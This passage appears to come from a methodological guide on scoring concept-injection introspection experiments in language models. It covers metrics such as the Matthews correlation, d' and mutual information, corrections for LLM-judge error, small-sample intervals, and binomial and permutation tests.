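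In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend the Matthews correlation because it is high only if the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Their later paper with Tötsch gives the example of a classifier with 90,000 hits, 10,000 misses, 1 false positive and 9 correct "no" answers. Fewer than one in a thousand of its "no" answers are right, which lowers its Matthews correlation to 0.03 but leaves its balanced accuracy at 90%.

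The same sensitivity makes the Matthews correlation a poor measure of distance from guessing. Chicco and colleagues agree, and say that only informedness and balanced accuracy measure this distance without distortion. They compare a classifier that is right on 70% of each class, tested on equal classes, with one that is right on 80% of each class, tested on data with 5% positives. The second classifier is better but has the lower Matthews correlation, 0.3 against 0.4. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* also objects that when two classifiers have the same *J*, the Matthews correlation is higher for the one whose answers are split less evenly between "yes" and "no". With equal classes, a model with an 80% hit rate and 20% false positives gets 0.60, while one with a 60% hit rate and no false positives gets 0.65. That difference may be useful to someone who wants "yes" answers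 to be trustworthy, but it doesn't reflect how well the model tells the two conditions apart.

Balanced accuracy or, with two classes, the hit rate minus the false-positive rate is therefore the best measure of whether a model or probe can distinguish internal states. Both are comparable between studies with different proportions of control trials. The Matthews correlation is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a detector's "yes" and "no" answers, but only if the test data have the same prevalence as the setting where people will use the detector. In an injection study, the experimenter chooses the prevalence. One can recompute the scores as if all classes were the same size, as Opitz does for several measures and *Mind your prevalence!* does for the Matthews correlation, but this removes the information about prevalence that was the reason for using the Matthews correlation. Kappa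 was designed to measure agreement between two judges when neither is the standard of truth, so it is a natural choice for comparing a language model that grades free-form answers with a human who checks them.

None of these scores replaces the results for each class. In a contest to classify the sentiment of tweets, one of the two joint winners by balanced accuracy correctly classified 88%, 51% and 65% of the tweets in the three classes. Opitz notes that the fifth-placed system got 70%, 64% and 67% right and had higher overall accuracy. Its balanced accuracy was only about one point lower, and many users would prefer it. The report should also include the formula for each score, since terms such as "balanced accuracy" and "macro F1" do not always have the same meaning. Opitz checked 42 papers describing such contests and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula.

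### Chance when the model names the concept freely

When a model can name any concept, there is no fixed number of classes from which to calculate chance. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large models and asked what the injected thought was about. Depending on the layer, Qwen named the concept correctly in 1.3% to 13.9% of coherent responses, and Llama in 0.7% to 12.9%. They tested whether these rates were above zero, which is too low a standard because a single lucky match is enough to meet it. A chance level of 1/821 would also be wrong, because the models never saw the list and did not guess evenly from it. "Apple" alone made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses.

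The chance of a lucky match depends on which words the model tends to say, which concepts are on the list and how lenient the grader is. Lederman and Mahowald told their grader, another language model, to be very lenient and to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "cold" for "snow". Their concepts included Lindsey's original 50, among them oceans, aquariums, fountains, snow and frosts. A model that answered "water" every time would get no credit under exact word matching, but with this grader it might get credit for three to five of those 50, or 6% to 10%, without detecting anything.

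Researchers can estimate this chance level by pairing the model's reply from each trial with concepts injected in other trials, then giving each pair to the same grader with the same instructions. The chance level is the share of these mismatched pairs that the grader accepts. For example, suppose a study injects 50 different concepts, once each, and the grader accepts 10 replies, or 20%. Pairing each reply with the 49 wrong concepts makes 2,450 pairs. If the grader accepts 98 of these, chance is 4%, and luck would produce about 2 of the 10 successes. The kappa formula then gives (0.20 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 0.17.

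The replies have to come from injected trials, because control trials may contain no guesses. Neither of Lederman and Mahowald's models claimed a detection on any control trial, so there were no names to match. It is also better to pair replies from the same layer and injection strength, because the words the model guesses most often can change with both. In a large study, a random sample of pairs is enough.

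For Lederman and Mahowald's data, the correction would probably be small. "Apple" was not on their list, but fruit, banana, cherry and lemon were. If the grader accepted "apple" for those four, it would match a random concept about 0.5% of the time. Broader answers would match more often, but chance is unlikely to account for a rate as high as 13.9%. In a study with a few dozen concepts and a lenient grader, chance could account for a much larger share of the successes.

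## Reading a confusion matrix with few trials per cell

Balanced accuracy and kappa each reduce a confusion matrix to one number. The matrix also shows which answers a model favours and how far to trust each answer, but a small study has little data on either. The invented study's 40 answers fall into 16 cells, and no cell holds more than seven.

### Rows and columns

Each row of the matrix contains the trials on which the researchers injected one concept. The ocean row has 7 right answers out of 10, so the hit rate for ocean is 70%. Each column contains the trials on which the model gave one answer. The model answered "ocean" 20 times and was right 7 times, so the precision of that answer is 35%. It gave the other 13 "ocean" answers on the 30 trials with a different concept.

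Justice has the opposite pattern. The model recognised it on only 4 of 10 trials, but it answered "justice" just 7 times, so 57% of those answers were right. The rows show that the model recognises ocean best, but the columns show that "ocean" is also its least reliable answer.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a case of this when their prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect. When they injected "programming", the model put 99.7% of its probability on the right answer, but averaged over injections of all nine concepts, it still put 43% on "programming". They call the ratio of these two figures the lift, which is 2.3 for "programming". The model put 39% on "love" when "love" was injected and 4.8% on average, so the lift was 8.1. If all concepts are equally common, precision is the lift divided by the number of concepts, which gives 26% for "programming" and 89% for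 "love".

But lift ignores how rare an answer is. "Cats" had a lift of 2.1, but the model picked it only 0.4% of the time when it was the right answer. "Death" had a lift of 0.6, so the model was less likely to answer "death" after an injection of death than on average. The same model identified death 89% of the time with another prompt.

### Sensitivity and response habits

A model can get a high hit rate for a concept either by recognising it well or by naming it readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe an observer who has some amount of evidence on each trial and says yes if it exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The evidence varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and the curve sits higher when a signal is present. Sensitivity,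 or d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, gives the formula

d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-positive rate and z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

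The response habit, *c*, is the distance from the neutral point, where the two curves cross, to the threshold. Measured from the peak of the no-signal curve, the threshold is at −z(*F*) and the neutral point is at d'/2, so

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2.

A negative *c* means a bias toward answering yes. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-positive rate of 30.85% have z values of 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and *c* is −0.5.

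We can treat each concept in the invented study as a yes-or-no question. For ocean, *H* is 7/10 and *F* is 13/30, so d' is 0.52 + 0.17 = 0.69.

| Concept | Named on its own trials | Named on other trials | Precision | d' | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 7 of 10 | 13 of 30 | 35% | 0.69 | −0.18 |
| Justice | 4 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 57% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Anger | 4 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 57% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
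| Music | 3 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Ocean has the highest hit rate and the lowest d'. The ranking by d' is weak evidence of a difference in sensitivity, because each d' has a standard error of about 0.5 even if all the answers are independent. The bias toward answering "ocean" is better established, because the standard errors for *c* are half as large and the gap between ocean and the other concepts is wider. The four rows only describe the data, since the model chose one of four concepts on each trial and every "ocean" answer ruled out the other three.

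### What a single cell can support

The model answered "ocean" on four justice trials and "anger" on one. This is weak evidence that it represents justice as closer to oceans than to anger. If both mistakes were equally likely, five mistakes would split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5% of the time (12 of 32 possible sequences).

Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the reader chose this comparison after seeing the table. The justice and anger rows each have six wrong answers. If each wrong answer were equally likely to be any of the three wrong concepts, the chance that some concept would collect at least four of the six would be 30% in each row. For music, with seven wrong answers, the chance that some concept would collect at least five would be 14%. The chance of at least one such cluster in the three rows would be 58%.

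The repeated samples add to the problem. All four correct answers for justice came from the second wording, so at least three of the four "ocean" answers must have come from the first. Those answers may reflect something about that prompt.

There is more data on the overall preference for "ocean", because it draws on the whole column. Of the 19 wrong answers on justice, anger and music trials, 13 were "ocean". If wrong answers were independent and evenly spread, 13 or more would be "ocean" in about two studies in a thousand. Clustering weakens this evidence too, but the wrong answers favor "ocean" in all three rows.

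Someone who still finds the confusion between justice and ocean interesting can test it on new data. That means naming the two cells to compare before running any trials, writing new wordings, and leaving out the original 40 answers because they suggested the hypothesis.

### Mutual information in a small table

Some studies measure a whole confusion matrix by its mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. The formula is

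MI = Σ *P*(*i*, *j*) × log₂ [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*))],

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share of trials with concept *i* and answer *j*, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the overall shares of that concept and that answer. Four equally common concepts allow at most 2 bits. The invented study has 0.17.

Guessing doesn't give zero on average. Mutual information is never negative, and random scatter in the counts pushes it up. With *R* rows, *C* columns and *N* independent trials, the upward bias is about

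(*R* − 1)(*C* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2).

This follows from a standard test of whether rows and columns are related. The test statistic, *G*, equals the mutual information multiplied by 2*N* ln 2, and it averages about (*R* − 1)(*C* − 1) when rows and columns are unrelated. For the invented study, the bias is 9 / (80 × 0.693), or 0.16 bits, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.17 bits. If the answers are clustered with the design effect of 2.2 used earlier, the expected bias rises to about 0.36 bits.

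The 45% accuracy is still evidence despite this result. Mutual information measures any relationship between concepts and answers, including consistent mistakes, so random scatter in all 16 cells adds noise to it. Accuracy depends only on the four diagonal cells, which makes it the more powerful measure when the hypothesis is that the answers will match the injected concepts.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report 1.66 bits for nine concepts, out of a possible 3.17, in the best of their 24 prompt settings. The bias formula does not apply to this figure, which was calculated from probabilities rather than counts, but it would apply if someone repeated the study by sampling answers. With ten answers for each concept, guessing alone would produce an estimate of about half a bit, not far below the 0.61 bits that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found when they described the injection accurately but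 supplied no document. With so few answers per cell, shuffling the labels gives a better estimate of the bias than the formula does.

### Lindsey's injected-thoughts experiment

Yes-or-no detection has a smaller confusion matrix, with rows for injected and control trials and columns for "yes" and "no". Lindsey began the injection just before the question and continued it throughout the answer. The experiment used strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through the model. Each combination of strength and layer had 50 trials, with vectors drawn from those for the 50 words.

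Claude Opus 4.1 did best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, succeeding on about 20% of trials at strength 2. Lindsey picked this setting for its results, so the figure may be somewhat inflated. At low strengths the model usually denied detecting anything, while at high strengths the concept took over the reply, as when an injection of "vegetables" made the model claim that fruits and vegetables were good for it. The production versions of the models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, though some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many.

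Lindsey also injected random vectors. The model detected them only when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then on just 9 of 100 trials. These 9 trials count detection alone, because a random vector has no known meaning to check the model's answer against. The 20% for concept vectors counts only trials on which the model also named the concept, so the detection rate for those vectors was at least 20%.

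Another control tested whether injection makes a model say "yes" regardless of the question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. This is evidence against a strong bias towards "yes", but a weaker bias may not show up on questions with such obvious answers. Under signal detection theory, adding half a standard deviation to the evidence for "yes" would raise a 50% rate of "yes" answers to 69%, but a 0.1% rate to only 0.5%.

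Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls support this. They treated 16 of Lindsey's questions as having a firm "no" and the other four as confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids. They also added questions with a firm "yes" and matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. When the prompt described the injection accurately, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points for questions with firm answers, by up to 8 points for matters of opinion, and by up to 25.8 points for confusing questions. With some background documents, it changed more for the confusing questions than for the question about injection. The largest change for the injection question was still greater, at 39.1 points, but four confusing questions are too few to estimate how much the probability changes for such questions in general.

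### What zero false positives can show

Zero false positives in 100 independent control trials is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3% (a one-sided 95% bound). If the true rate is *f*, the probability of no false positives is (1 − *f*)^100, which falls to 5% when *f* is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. With at least a few dozen trials, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Lederman and Mahowald's 30 control trials on their Qwen model also produced no false positives, so the bound there is 9.5%. For ten trials without a false positive, it would be 26%.

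The 9 claims in 100 trials with random vectors are a rate of 9%, well above the 3% bound, so the large random vectors probably had an effect. Such effects may not amount to reports on an internal state, because detection could have other explanations, such as a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

The bound applies only to the prompt the researchers used. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, the model said yes on 20% of trials with no injection and on 42% of the 50 trials with an injection. Only 2 of the 50 replies on injection trials suggested awareness of the injected concept. A hundred control trials with no false positives on one question are therefore weak evidence about the false-positive rate on another.

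Lindsey's overall score for each model has a related problem. It subtracts the false positive rate from the rate of correct identifications, but only a correct identification requires naming the right concept. Suppose a model claims a detection on 60% of injected trials, names the right concept on a third of those, and claims a detection on 30% of control trials. Its net score is 20 − 30 = −10 percentage points, even though it claims detections twice as often on injected trials as on control trials.

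Subtracting false positives doesn't change the score for Opus 4.1, because it had none. It matters for the models without assistant training that Lindsey tested, which had fairly high false-positive rates and no net score above zero. We can't tell from these scores whether a model failed to detect injections or only failed to name them. It would be clearer to compare how often a model claims to detect an injection on injected and control trials, and separately compare how often it names the injected concept correctly with the rate expected by chance.

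### How prompts change both rates

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* shows how much the two rates can depend on the prompt. They gave their Qwen model a description of the injection and one of several background documents. The text of the conversation was identical with and without the injection. With no document, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document arguing that introspection is possible, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

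The document might have made the model either more willing to say yes or better at telling the conditions apart. Without the document, the model's sensitivity (d') was 0.13. If only its threshold for saying yes had dropped, raising false positives from 0.2% to 0.8%, the hit rate would have risen to about 1.1%. It rose to 39.9%, which gives a d' of about 2.2. These values are rough because they come from probabilities averaged over concepts, but a greater willingness to say yes can't alone explain the result.

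The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Without it, the model's balanced accuracy was 75.2%. With it, the false-positive rate rose to 97% and balanced accuracy fell to 37.9%, which implies a hit rate of about 73%. The model therefore said yes less often after an injection than without one, although a 73% hit rate would look like strong detection on its own. Its d' is about −1.3. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to confusion between the two responses, but here the injection itself made the model less likely to say yes.

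Across 16 prompt settings with the Qwen model, random noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors of the same size. In one setting, however, noise raised it by 10.9 points, so a control that works with one prompt may not work with others.

Stanislaw and Todorov object that the hit rate minus the false-positive rate mixes sensitivity with response bias. Suppose injection raises the evidence by one standard deviation. A neutral threshold gives 69% hits and 31% false positives, a difference of 38 points. A stricter threshold with 5% false positives gives 26% hits, a difference of 21 points, and one with 1% false positives gives 9% hits, a difference of 8 points. In all three cases d', which measures the shift in standard deviations, is 1. It is therefore usually the better measure for comparing prompts that change a model's caution.

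It is only better if the two bell curves have the same width, and you can't test that from a single hit rate and false-positive rate. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal widths in three language models that answered factual questions. It used the probability the model gave its answer as the evidence that the answer was right. This evidence varied less for wrong answers than for right ones in all 42 conditions, and the estimated ratio of their standard deviations (wrong to right) was as low as 0.52.

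Injection is a different task, but similar curves would distort d' there too. Suppose the control curve's standard deviation is 0.6 times the injection curve's, and injection raises the average evidence by 1.5 control standard deviations. Then d' is 1.56 at a threshold that gives 5% false positives and 47% hits, but 0.90 at one that gives 50% false positives and 82% hits. Researchers who can read the model's probability of "yes" can avoid this problem by comparing the conditions at every threshold or by reporting the AUROC.

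### Rates of 0 and 1

d' cannot be computed when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, call the usual corrections arbitrary. Hautus compared two of them. The 1/(2*N*) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of trials behind that rate. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four cells, whether or not any of them is empty.

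With perfect scores, both rules produce a d' that depends only on the number of trials:

| Injected trials, all hits | Control trials, no false positives | d', 1/(2*N*) rule | d', log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.29 | 3.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.65 | 4.67 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.15 | 5.16 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.58 | 6.58 |

With 100 trials of each kind, a model that never makes a mistake will get a d' of 5.15. A model with a true hit rate of 99% and a true false-positive rate of 1% has a true d' of 4.65, but it will also get 5.15 whenever it has a perfect score, which happens about 13% of the time. Readers can't tell these two models apart from a d' of 5.15. A study that reports this figure should also give the counts.

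The correction can matter just as much when only one rate is extreme. For 10 successes in 50 injected trials, similar to Opus 4.1's best result, and no false positives, the 1/(2*N*) rule gives a d' of 0.80 with 10 control trials, 1.73 with 100 and 2.45 with 1,000. With 100 control trials, using the upper bound of 3% as the false-positive rate gives a cautious d' of about 1.05.

Hautus simulated 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sensitivity, threshold and number of trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its average estimate of d' was always below the true value. The 1/(2*N*) rule could err in either direction. In one case, its average estimate was 0.56 when the true d' was 1, with 100 trials and a 95% false-positive rate. The log-linear rule is therefore the safer default, and applying it to every condition keeps comparisons consistent. Graded answers reduce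 the need for correction, because most thresholds then leave some errors of each kind.

### Errors by the grader

All these rates assume that someone has scored the answers correctly. Lindsey's grader was the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how such a judge shifts a rate. Let θ be the true success rate, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of true successes it accepts) and *q*₀ its specificity (the share of failures it rejects). The observed rate is on average

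*p* = θ × *q*₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − *q*₀),

and solving for the true rate gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of true successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. An observed success rate of 20% then implies a true rate of (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 17%. The judge's error rate is the same for successes and failures, but false acceptances outnumber false rejections because most replies are failures. If the model never succeeded, the observed rate would still be about 5%.

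Scoring errors can also make the observed rate lower than the true one. In Cacioli's study, a program compared answers with lists of accepted ones, and a human check of 1,200 of its decisions found a false-match rate of 1.3% and a missed-match rate of 30.1%. At those error rates, an observed match rate of 20% would imply a true rate of about 27%.

The correction adds uncertainty, because researchers must estimate the judge's error rates from replies that humans have also scored. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate is

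[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of scored trials, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of failures and successes in the human-checked set. Suppose the 20% comes from 50 trials, and the humans checked 20 failures and 20 successes, with the judge right on 19 of each. The standard error rises from 5.7 points for the raw rate to 7.8 for the corrected one. The checked failures contribute 25 times as much variance as the checked successes, so when successes are rare, most of the human effort should go into checking failures.

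If the judge has the same error rates on injected and control trials, its errors multiply the gap between the hit rate and the false-positive rate by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, or 0.9 in the example, so they can't create a gap where none exists. But the error rates may well differ, because control replies are mostly plain denials and injected replies are often harder to classify. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. A judge with a 5% error rate on plain denials would have produced about five false positives in 100 controls, so a count of zero suggests that it classifies plain denials well, but doesn't show how well it classifies denials that mention the injected word.

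The judge's error rates can also differ between the models under study. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two language models' answers to biology questions. The judge's Youden's *J*, which equals *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both can reverse a comparison, and Fiedler found a case where the corrected estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The same could happen in an injection study. A judge might accept 95% of successes from both models, but wrongly accept 5% of the first model's failures and 15% of the second's. An observed rate of 20% for each would then imply a true rate of 17% for the first model and 6% for the second. Humans should therefore check replies from every model in a comparison, and from both injected and control trials.

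## Intervals and p-values for a small accuracy

Even if every answer is scored correctly, a result of 18 right out of 40 still needs an interval and a p-value, and some common methods for computing them fail in small studies.

### Where the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval, which Miller gives for language-model tests, is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For an observed accuracy *p̂* from *N* independent trials, the standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*N*). With 18 right out of 40, the accuracy is 45% and the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 30% to 60%.

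The formula can mislead because it estimates a score's uncertainty from the score itself. If a model gets 0 out of 10, the standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. A score of 10 out of 10 also gives a zero-width interval, at 100%. A score of 1 out of 10 gives an interval from −9% to 29%. The lower limit is impossible, and better methods show that the upper limit is too low.

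*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, measures how much this matters. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, says that averages of many independent draws roughly follow a bell curve, which is where the 1.96 comes from.) The researchers drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

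The shortfall is much larger in smaller samples. With 10 questions, the same set-up implies coverage of about 77%, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores. If true accuracies are spread evenly, every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so 2 datasets in 11 have a zero-width interval that can't contain the true value. With 100 questions, this happens in 2 datasets out of 101, which accounts for about 2 of the 2.5 percentage points of shortfall.

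The usual interval is tolerable for middling scores. With a true accuracy of 45% and 40 trials, it contains the true value about 94% of the time. It is useless for a false-positive rate near zero, which is what researchers hope to find in injection studies. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the data many times, have the same weakness, because resampling ten right answers can only produce ten right answers. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely.

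### Intervals that work in small samples

Two methods held up at every sample size in those simulations. The Wilson interval starts from the candidate values for the true accuracy. It keeps every value θ for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that θ itself implies, √(θ(1 − θ)/*N*). Solving for θ gives

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*N*) ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*N*),

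with *z* = 1.96. For 18 out of 40, the centre is (0.45 + 0.048) / 1.096 = 0.454 and the interval extends 0.147 either way, from 31% to 60%. The centre is where the score would be if the model had answered about four extra trials and got half of them right. This pull towards 50% keeps the interval inside the possible range and stops it from collapsing.

The other method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution of belief about the true accuracy before seeing the data, and updates it. If the prior treats all accuracies as equally likely, then after *S* right answers in *N* trials the updated distribution is

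Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*).

The 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of this distribution. For 18 out of 40, the distribution is Beta(19, 23), and the interval again runs from 31% to 60%.

A third method, the Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval, contains every value of the true accuracy that an exact test would not reject. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

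| Result | Usual | Wilson | Bayesian, even prior | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% | 0% to 45% |
| 18 of 40 | 30% to 60% | 31% to 60% | 31% to 60% | 29% to 62% |

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals are almost identical here, but they mean different things. The Bayesian interval is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, given the prior. That interpretation doesn't apply to the Wilson interval, which is a confidence interval.

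The simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated them with other distributions and with fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%. A mismatched prior tended to make the intervals too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual interval. For a single accuracy, the Wilson interval is the simpler choice because you don't have to justify a prior.

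The Bayesian method is more useful for scores that are not simple averages. Suppose a model claims a detection on 10 of 50 injected trials and on none of 100 control trials. To get an interval for the difference, one can draw a few thousand hit rates from Beta(11, 41) and as many false-positive rates from Beta(1, 101), subtract them in pairs, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The interval runs from about 10 to 32 percentage points. It allows for uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which the usual formula treats as zero. The same approach works for F1 or the Matthews correlation, if one draws all four cells of the confusion matrix together.

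All these intervals assume independent trials. With the design effect of 2.2 from earlier, the 40 trials are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the Wilson interval widens to between 25% and 67%, so its lower end is at the chance level.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, where each cluster had its own success rate scattered around the overall one. Methods that ignored the clusters, including Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, failed, and so did Miller's clustered standard errors. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size.

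These simulations are good evidence against using an ordinary interval on clustered data, but weaker evidence that the Bayesian model would do as well on real data. The simulated clusters were very uniform internally, with an intraclass correlation above 0.59 in half of the datasets, compared with about 0.26 to 0.35 in the real examples in earlier sections. The Bayesian model also assumed the same distribution of cluster strength that had generated the data. The clustered formula lacked the adjustments for small numbers of clusters that MacKinnon and colleagues describe.

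### The exact binomial test

To find out how often guessing would produce 18 right answers or more, add up the probabilities of all those scores. If each answer is right with probability *c*, independently of the others, then

*p* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *c^i* × (1 − *c*)^(*N* − *i*), for *i* from *S* to *N*,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *N* answers are right. With 40 trials and four equally common concepts, the results around the boundary are:

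| Right answers out of 40 | Accuracy | One-sided p-value against 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 35.0% | 0.103 |
| 15 | 37.5% | 0.054 |
| 16 | 40.0% | 0.026 |
| 17 | 42.5% | 0.012 |
| 18 | 45.0% | 0.005 |

At the conventional threshold of 0.05, a result needs at least 16 right answers to be significant. These p-values are one-sided, because they count only scores at least as high as the observed one. A one-sided test is suitable for checking whether a model beats chance, but researchers have to choose it before seeing the results. An unexpectedly low score, such as the balanced accuracy of 37.9% that one document produced in Llama, has a one-sided p-value close to 1. A researcher who then tests the other direction has run two tests.

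Neuroscientists had the same problem when they began training classifiers on brain recordings. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) generated random noise, divided it into arbitrary classes and trained standard classifiers to distinguish them. With small samples and two classes, some classifiers reached 70% accuracy or more.

Combrisson and Jerbi published a table of thresholds for different sample sizes, which later studies have used. Each threshold has to be exceeded, and it is easy to miss this. They computed it with a software function that, as *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of speech decoding, explains, returns the smallest count whose cumulative probability reaches 95%. For 40 trials and four classes, that count is 15, or 37.5%. But 15 right answers have a p-value of 0.054, so the lowest significant score is 16. Adding one right answer to each of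 their thresholds gives the scores that a study needs:

| Trials | Lowest significant score, two classes | Lowest significant score, four classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 9 (45%) |
| 40 | 26 (65%) | 16 (40%) |
| 100 | 59 (59%) | 33 (33%) |
| 200 | 113 (56.5%) | 61 (30.5%) |
| 500 | 269 (53.8%) | 142 (28.4%) |

At least one published study made this mistake. *See, Hear, or Feel*, which tested a four-choice brain-computer interface, counted a participant's result as significant at 8 right out of 18 or 24 out of 72. The exact p-values are 0.057 and 0.070. Combrisson and Jerbi's text also mistakenly gives 70% as the threshold for *p* < 0.001 with 40 trials and two classes. Their table gives 75%, and 28 right out of 40 (70%) has a p-value of about 0.008. Computing the p-value for the observed count is safer than looking up a threshold.

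Like the intervals, these p-values and thresholds assume independent trials. After allowing for the design effect of 2.2, the invented study's 45% accuracy is roughly equivalent to 8 correct out of 18 independent trials, which raises the p-value from 0.005 to about 0.06.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test takes the shuffled labels that served earlier to measure chance and turns them into a p-value. For a self-report study the steps are:

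1. Count the right answers with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the trials, leave the answers where they are, and count again.
3. Repeat the shuffle *B* times.
4. Compute *p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

The added 1 stands for the real labelling, which is one of the arrangements that chance could have produced. Without it, a study could report a p-value of 0, which would mean that guessing could never match the result. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.01. Using too few shuffles also makes the p-value noisy. If the exact value is 0.05, an estimate from 99 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.022, compared with 0.002 for 9,999 shuffles. There is no reason to use few shuffles for self-reports, because shuffling labels doesn't require running the model again.

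For the invented study, shuffling all 40 labels freely gives a p-value of about 0.003. This is slightly lower than the binomial p-value because the shuffles preserve the model's answers, half of which are "ocean", and with these answers the number of chance matches varies a little less.

A free shuffle treats the 40 answers as unrelated, just as the binomial test does. Shuffling whole clusters gives a different p-value. Suppose the model gave these answers, five for each concept and wording:

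| Injected concept | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 5 ocean | 2 ocean, 1 justice, 1 anger, 1 music |
| Justice | 4 ocean, 1 anger | 4 justice, 1 music |
| Anger | 2 ocean, 3 anger | 2 ocean, 1 justice, 1 anger, 1 music |
| Music | 3 ocean, 1 justice, 1 music | 2 ocean, 1 anger, 2 music |

If the five samples from one prompt form a cluster, they should keep a shared label when the labels are shuffled. There are 24 ways to assign the four concepts to the four groups within each wording, and 24 × 24 = 576 ways for both wordings together, which is few enough to check them all. Four of these assignments, including the real one, give at least 18 right answers, so the p-value is 4/576, or 0.007.

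But the clusters may be larger, because each concept's vector might push the model towards some arbitrary answer whatever the wording. In that case, all ten answers for a concept should move together, which leaves only 24 arrangements. Only the real one gives 18 right answers, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. With four concepts, this version of the test can't give a lower p-value, even for a model that got all 40 answers right.

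For a trained probe, step 2 also includes retraining on the shuffled labels. Training slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health recommend a binomial test for a classifier scored without cross-validation and a permutation test for one scored with it. In cross-validation, each example helps train the classifiers that label other examples, so the right and wrong answers are not independent even if the examples are.

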